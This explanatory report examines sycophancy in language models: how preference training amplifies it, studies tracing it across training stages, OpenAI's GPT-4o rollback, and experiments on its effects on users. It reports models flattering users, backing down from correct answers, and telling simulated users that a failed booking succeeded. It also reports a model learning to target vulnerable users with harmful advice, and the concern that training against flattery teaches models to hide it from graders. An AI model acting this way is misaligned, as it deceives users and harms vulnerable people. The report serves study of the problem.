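In *pre-training*, the developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The result, a base model, can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, the developer trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer in each pair labeled. People supply the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though AI judges now supply many of them. Some developers then add a stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as math problems.

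The usual form of preference training starts with a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The developer fits the scores to the raters' choices by assuming that the chance of answer A beating answer B is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50 percent chance, and A's chance approaches 100 percent as its lead grows. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximize

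expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from the starting model's. It discourages the chatbot from producing odd text that happens to score well, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times *e*^(*r*/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut, known as DPO, that is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model.

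### How a small bias becomes a large one

Suppose a user of the cooking app believes that chili needs cinnamon. One answer agrees, and an equally good one recommends leaving it out. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

With only two possible answers, full optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(gap/β). If the gap is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the multiplier is *e*⁴, or about 55. A model that initially agreed half the time would then agree 98 percent of the time, although 45 percent of raters preferred the other answer.

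| β | Starts at 50% agreement, 55% of raters choose it | Starts at 1% agreement, 55% of raters choose it | Starts at 50% agreement, 45% of raters choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 36% | 2% |

The middle column shows why the earlier stages matter even if raters are the problem. Preference training multiplies the model's existing tendency to agree, so it adds much less agreement when the model starts out almost never agreeing.

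The last column shows the optimistic case, in which the user asks about two-day-old rice instead and enough raters know it's unsafe that only 45 percent choose the flattering reply. The same training then almost eliminates that reply. Preference training removes flattery when raters notice the error and amplifies it when they don't, much as reputation works for wine but fails for car repairs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Under weak optimization, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase agreement, even if correcting answers earn more on average. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent an increase.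 Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the 98 percent is a limit rather than a prediction of what training will produce.

### Early evidence about raters and users

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether models repeat a user's opinions. They wrote short biographies of fictional users, such as a 38-year-old PhD candidate at MIT, and had each user ask about politics, philosophy or language research. According to a summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large models already agreed with the user after pre-training, and RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. The study nevertheless became known as evidence against RLHF. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), credits it with introducing sycophancy as a bias that results from RLHF.

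The evidence about raters came a year later from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that the fault was widespread. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

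Sharma and colleagues then examined 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic used in training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55 percent in the chili example is realistic.

To find out when flattery is rated above truth, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote persuasive answers that agreed with each. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answers, because they were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the error, the reward model usually scored them higher, but it still scored the agreeing answers higher 45 percent of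 the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Answers repeated a user's mistakes less often when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed. Sharma and colleagues also noted that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

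Unlike paid raters, users have a personal stake in the answer, and their thumbs-up clicks cost the company nothing to collect. OpenAI used such clicks in training the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small, safety-tuned Llama model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users in a therapy-like chat gave good ratings when the chatbot supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging such wishes. In another setting, it learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had gone through.

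When only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to recognize them and give them bad advice, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. A company's average ratings would look fine, and so would its safety tests, since standard sycophancy benchmarks often showed no change. Having a second AI screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then talked users out of booking. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't establish how many real users do so, but it does show that a chatbot can learn to target such users even when they are rare.

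### Testing every stage

By 2024 the standard explanation for sycophancy was that people like agreement, reward models learn this, and preference training amplifies it. Few researchers had checked how sycophantic models were just before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) checked this in three open model families whose developers had published a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from every training stage.

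They used three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then argues with the model in four increasingly elaborate ways. The score is the share of cases in which the model abandons a correct answer.
- The test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's opinion when it has two options, so 50 percent is neutral.
- ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, many of them from Reddit. An AI judge checks whether the answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

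| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
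| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every comparison, the model scored at least 92 percent as high after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

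The 92 percent figure somewhat overstates their case because it counts the base model's existing sycophancy as an effect of SFT. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 12.7 points during SFT and 7.2 during preference training, so preference training caused more than a third of the total increase. On SycEval, SFT left all three models less sycophantic than their base models. The largest late increase was OLMo 3's 11.7-point rise on the opinion test, which came from the final stage of rewards for checkable answers. But the table rules out the simple version of the standard account, in which a neutral model learns to flatter from preference training.

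Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from others, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT, though this evidence is only correlational. The preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, as the standard account predicts.

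### Why other studies disagree

Three months earlier, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models. After OLMo 3 answered a question correctly, they told it, in 11 different ways, that it was wrong. The SFT checkpoint gave in 12 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent after preference training. In Tülu 3, however, they found a slight fall in this rate, as Yang and colleagues did on SycEval.

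Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's tendency to give in to pushback to the way its developers had made the preference pairs, rather than to raters or flattering examples. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the "better" answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the "worse" one. The large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Preference training moves a model toward whatever separates the two writers, apparently including habits that a reader can't see in the text. When Blank and colleagues trained the model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when they swapped the labels.

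The preference data contained only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the chatbot wrongly backed down, so cleaning the data is difficult. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a November follow-up, reports that removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

The two studies used different tests, and Yao and colleagues, who compared 13 checkpoints from five model families on two tasks, offer evidence that the difference matters. In one task, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model gave such claims some weight, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. In the other task, the user objected after the model had answered. When the user gave no reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, and every later checkpoint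 gave in more often than its base model. This increase was already present after SFT. Preference training then made it larger in OLMo 2 and smaller in Tülu 3.

Yao and colleagues also found a problem with counting changed answers. Suppose a model favors the right answer by 1 point on a log-odds scale, and a user's hint shifts it 2 points toward a wrong one, so its answer changes. If later training raises the initial preference to 3 points, the same hint no longer changes the answer, though the model gives the user's opinion just as much weight. Training after the base stage typically increased this preference two- to twentyfold. A benchmark would show an improvement, but the model would also have become harder to correct when it was wrong.

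The largest study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 checkpoints along 30 training paths in 10 model families. Each test presented a moral verdict as the model's own, for example that serving peanuts to a friend with a deadly allergy was wrong, and had the user dispute it. Most base models already gave in. In OLMo 3, the tendency rose sharply late in pre-training, when the developers mixed in examples of instructions and answers. Later training stages typically raised or lowered the average tendency to give in by about 11 percentage points. They had more influence on which questions a model gave in on, so two chatbots built from the same base model can give in on quite different questions.

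Some of the scores may not measure flattery. ELEPHANT scores jump most at SFT, especially for validating feelings and avoiding direct guidance. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a model rewrite blunt human replies to Reddit users so that they acknowledged the user's point of view. The rewrites kept the verdict that the user was in the wrong in 98 percent of cases, but scored as much more sycophantic. SFT may therefore have taught the three models tact as well as flattery, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. Batzner and colleagues add that none of the measures they reviewed includes people's own judgments of whether an answer is sycophantic.

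### From preference data to user profiles

Researchers at Meta avoided part of this problem by counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) examined three possible sources of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first examined human ratings, comparing how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The researchers call this preference for agreeable answers weak and find that it is often strongest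 where agreement is appropriate, as when the user is right.

A weak preference can still have a large effect. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with 55 percent in the chili example. The comparison is rough, because the more agreeable answers may also have been better, and a good reward model can learn to reward agreement only when the user is right. The study didn't include training any models on the ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the preference would turn into flattery.

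When users made invalid moral claims, voters in the Chatbot Arena dataset favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favored the less agreeable one. Developers decide who rates the answers and what to ask the raters, so the preferences they measure depend partly on their own choices.

The second source was the instructions that developers give to AI judges. The researchers had Claude write grading rules for pleasant-sounding values. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small model trained on rules for 20 such values showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than one trained on rules for their opposites. This effect was modest even though the researchers had selected values likely to cause trouble.

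The third source is the user profile that many assistants now keep, which is separate from training. Placing a one-paragraph profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 models, most of them commercial. It rose in all 14, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect in real use could differ. Companies sell personalization as an improvement, and it may be one in most respects.

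### Whose fault it is

Yang and colleagues argue that if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is mainly responsible for flattery, the blame moves from users' preferences to developers' decisions about training data. They point out that developers benefit when flattery increases use, while users bear most of the risk.

Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial models have, though size alone is probably not a serious objection. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that in Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters, agreement with users' opinions rose with both size and instruction tuning, a form of SFT. Huang and Cai included models with 70 billion parameters.

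A bigger problem is that humans supplied few of the preferences used to train these small models. According to Blank and colleagues, AI judges chose Tülu 3's preferred answers, and OLMo 3's came mostly from AI judges and from pairing a large model with a tiny one. Tests of preference training in such models are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a company trains on human approval. Human approval may also have influenced the models earlier. Commercial chatbots wrote much of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and those chatbots had already been through preference training. A small model that imitates their answers could pick up a tendency to agree that came from another company's raters.

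Commercial developers also have ratings from millions of their own users, and they don't publish checkpoints from each stage of training. The most direct evidence from inside a commercial training run still comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 2, where some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning and others didn't. So the standard account could be right about ChatGPT even if it is wrong about small open models.

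Differences among commercial models are strong evidence that developers matter. Without a user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. The models' makers serve broadly similar customers, so differences among users can't explain a range that wide. Some companies had evidently found ways to reduce or avoid the fault, at least on this test.

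If users' preferences are the main cause, the fault resembles the watermelon videos, because removing it means giving people less of what they reward. If developers' choices are the main cause, fixing it may require little more than better examples, different raters or rewritten grading rules. Not all of those choices are deliberate. OLMo 3's developers could have read every preference pair and still missed the problem, but they could have found it by telling the finished model a thousand times that it was wrong and counting how often it agreed.

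## The GPT-4o update and what OpenAI changed, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI did not run a test like that before it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The new version praised users so extravagantly that they made fun of it, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two explanations, and later that year dozens of its current and former employees talked to reporters, so outsiders can learn more about this decision than about most.

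### What went into the update

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine them into one updated model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. During reinforcement learning, the company scores answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. One of the changes, which OpenAI described in its longer explanation, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these signals.

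Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user of the cooking app asks about two-day-old rice, and the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Three planned changes each add 0.15 to the flattering answer's score. The starting model flatters half the time, and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.05. Full optimization then gives these results:

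| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| Any one | 0.15 | 5% |
| Any two | 0 | 50% |
| All three | −0.15 | 95% |

If an engineer tested each change separately and found flattery in 5 percent of answers, they might reasonably let it pass. (This figure is invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.) Only a test that measured flattery in the combined model would reveal the problem.

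### What OpenAI's checks measured

OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways:

- Offline evaluations used prepared sets of questions to check math, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users who wanted help doing harm.
- An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users. They seemed to like it.
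- Expert testers spent time talking with the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check." Some of them thought that its behavior felt slightly off.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision the company described a week later as "the wrong call."

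The A/B test was also less independent than it seems, because it counted thumbs-up clicks and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such clicks. The model would probably have done well even if its answers had not improved. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let A/B tests and automated evaluations overrule the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight, since a company would release very few models if it held back every one that felt slightly off to somebody.

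Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times by interviewing more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. By their account, engineers built many versions of the update and sent the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to A/B testing. A version that staff came to call HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its posts, OpenAI mentions that users liked the model, but not that it raised retention.

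Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI began measuring its audience in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said OpenAI watches this rate "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Social media companies make the same revealed-preference argument for their feeds.

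The two accounts differ most over what the expert testers reported. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, though, better measurement might not have been enough, because some staff had already identified the fault and OpenAI still relied on the metrics.

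### Three days of HH, three months of GG

OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. Its most vocal users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and got them.

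By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the model. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then.

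OpenAI made this repair about as quickly as one can be made. Facebook took around three years to stop giving posts points for angry reactions. OpenAI also withdrew a version that had apparently brought more users back each day, whereas Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" repair because people were opening the app less often.

The version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic to some degree, though the company's posts described it as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March update that staff called GG. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default for another three months.

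The first sign of trouble with the spring updates had come in March, when delighted users emailed Altman and other executives. They said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was helping them grasp mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said these emails alerted the company to a new kind of behavior. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of psychological distress.

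The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or made one worse. But a company that waits for complaints will learn little from users who think highly of the chatbot, because they are unlikely to complain.

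### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

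OpenAI took longer to make one change that might have reduced use. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress for months, until reports appeared of severe effects on some users, but ChatGPT now suggests breaks.

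The main repair came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. Changing a system prompt is easy but has a limited effect, so the company changed the training. It took conversations resembling real ones, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives these scores on a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better:

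| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less often among paying users. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a 69 percent fall could mean a drop from 10 percent of answers to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

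The comparison was with the GPT-4o that people were using that summer, not with HH. So the model that remained after the rollback still flattered users at about three times GPT-5's rate, and OpenAI removed most of that flattery once it trained against it.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on LessWrong, gives a reason to be cautious about these scores. It accepts that making the flattery less blatant was a large improvement but warns that, in the longer run, training against a particular bad behavior teaches a model to hide it better. If OpenAI used similar graders to train and test the model, flattery subtle enough to get past the training graders would probably get past the test graders too. Outside evidence on a related fault is reassuring. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns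 that developed over a long conversation.

### The protest and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were upset. They found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* concluded that even people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a chatbot, and that companies should give users months to move to a new one.

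*Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that makes its product less addictive and hears from angry smokers. Newgas wrote that OpenAI could conclude that sycophancy is terrifying or that it accounts for much of a model's popularity. But Newgas also thought that many of the complaints were about a botched launch that had left users with lower limits and less capable models. Users therefore had different reasons for wanting GPT-4o back.

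OpenAI explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth." A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, as the experiment with tactful replies to Reddit users showed. OpenAI tried to separate the two when it made GPT-5 friendlier soon after launch. Its announcement, quoted in the developer forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, promised small touches like "Good question" and reported that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. But such praise is flattery when the question isn't good, and a developer in the thread complained that "Great question!" was now turning up in answers where it hadn't been before.

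That October, OpenAI released an update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, that it said reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. But the same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Customers could now also choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly."

Also in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange." He wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who spoke to the Times. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. The message shows that managers saw the model's lower appeal as a commercial problem within three months of its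 release, but not that anyone proposed bringing back the flattery.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though developers could still build products on it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that the protest had "directly shaped" the personalities of two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of the replies.

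The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o after its return, so the 0.1 percent figure may understate demand for it. If the figure covers all users and one in twenty pays, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of subscribers. Some other subscribers may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because the newer models had become more like it.

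Later updates still pursued both goals. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default in 2026, to answer more directly "while keeping the warmth and personality" that people enjoy, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*. Four weeks later, OpenAI replaced it with a revised version. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead who said the revision was less sycophantic but gave no figure.

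### How OpenAI's models score in late 2026

Sycophancy is now harder to track from one model to the next in OpenAI's published figures. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the default models OpenAI introduced in August, covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm but has no sycophancy test. In October 2026, the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus was still quoting the previous year's GPT-5 figures in its article on ChatGPT's flattery, *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending").

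The nearest substitute is the test for emotional reliance, in which simulated users try to get the model to break OpenAI's rules. In August, 96.1 percent of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's answers followed the rules, compared with 98.9 percent for the previous default. OpenAI considered the two models comparable on this test and saw no increase in bad responses in trials with real users. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

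Outside researchers have measured sycophancy in the newer models directly. *FIGS (2026)*, a benchmark published in September, tested eight models on 390 extended conversations in which the model might flatter the user, and on 110 in which the user deserved support. Each model faced the scenarios twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a prompt that told it to put accuracy first. The results for two of the models were:

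| Model | System prompt | Failed by flattering | Failed to give deserved support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |

GPT-6 Astra flattered users in more than a quarter of the scenarios in *FIGS*. Researchers designed the scenarios to elicit flattery, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. The result also can't be compared with GPT-5's score of 0.052, because OpenAI measured GPT-5's responses to fixed messages. In *FIGS*, 94 percent of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test that doesn't let the conversation develop could miss most of them.

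A single instruction removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's flattery, so OpenAI could reduce it further with little engineering work. But the same instruction made the model withhold support from about one in seven people who deserved it, and across the eight models about half of these new failures were severe. OpenAI therefore has a reason besides profit not to use this instruction. It might get better results through training, as it did with GPT-5.

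Other evidence places OpenAI in the middle of the industry. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework (2026)*, an October comparison of ten models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, fell in between. Models flattered people more over personal conflicts than over conflicts at work. Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has improved. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some find it as bad as ever, but the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

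### Whether the market worked

The April episode fits the optimistic account in several ways. Users noticed the fault within hours, knew which product was responsible and said so in public. OpenAI had an older version ready, so it could fix the fault with little effort. It acted before any regulator could, and its next major model was much less sycophantic.

It is less clear that customers caused the rollback by leaving. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reported that HH lost users, and the A/B test had suggested the opposite. HH wasn't available long enough to show whether people would have tired of the flattery after a few weeks, as OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback implies, or gone on enjoying it. Embarrassment is a more likely explanation for the rollback than lost revenue, but it depends on a fault being obvious enough to joke about. GG's flattery was milder, and it was reduced by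 a change in training rather than by mockery.

GPT-5 removed much of the flattery that remained after the rollback, and OpenAI released it even though some customers liked it less. Concern about vulnerable users seems to have been at least part of the reason, so the repair isn't good evidence of what commercial pressure does by itself. The more pessimistic reading is that OpenAI removed only the flattery users could see, which is too harsh on the company, and that users' demand then brought back a milder form.

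The second half is partly right. Paying customers did get GPT-4o back for six months, and OpenAI says they led it to make the model's successors warmer. But nobody has published a series of measurements showing that false agreement rose again along with the warmth, and OpenAI, in its one statement on the subject, said it did not.

A Stanford study of the known weaknesses of language models gives the pessimists more support. According to Gubailovsky's November 2026 Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), nearly half of these weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them, and the newest models almost never cited works that don't exist. Three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. The study covered language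 models in general, so it doesn't contradict the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But a user can catch an invented reference by looking it up, and may simply be pleased to hear that a bad plan is good.

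## What flattery does to users and whether they choose it, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments to test whether people act on a chatbot's flattery and whether they prefer a chatbot that flatters them. Flattery would do little harm if users enjoyed hearing that a bad plan was good but ignored the praise, as they may.

### One flattering conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal *Science*, first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

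- On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers approved in 39 percent of cases, and the models' average was 48 percent higher.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models approved in 51 percent of cases.
- On 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they approved in 47 percent.

Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This figure seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from the zero approvals on Reddit.

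They then registered their hypotheses and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. For example, someone who skipped a friend's dinner party without calling might ask a chatbot whether that was so bad. One version of the chatbot would say they clearly needed the rest, while the other would point out that the friend had cooked for eight. In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering version approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table compares people who got flattery with people who got disapproval.

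| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. A friendlier tone did not change how people judged the conflict. Those who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

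People nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They trusted it more and rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair." Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the flattery that does the harm also attracts users.

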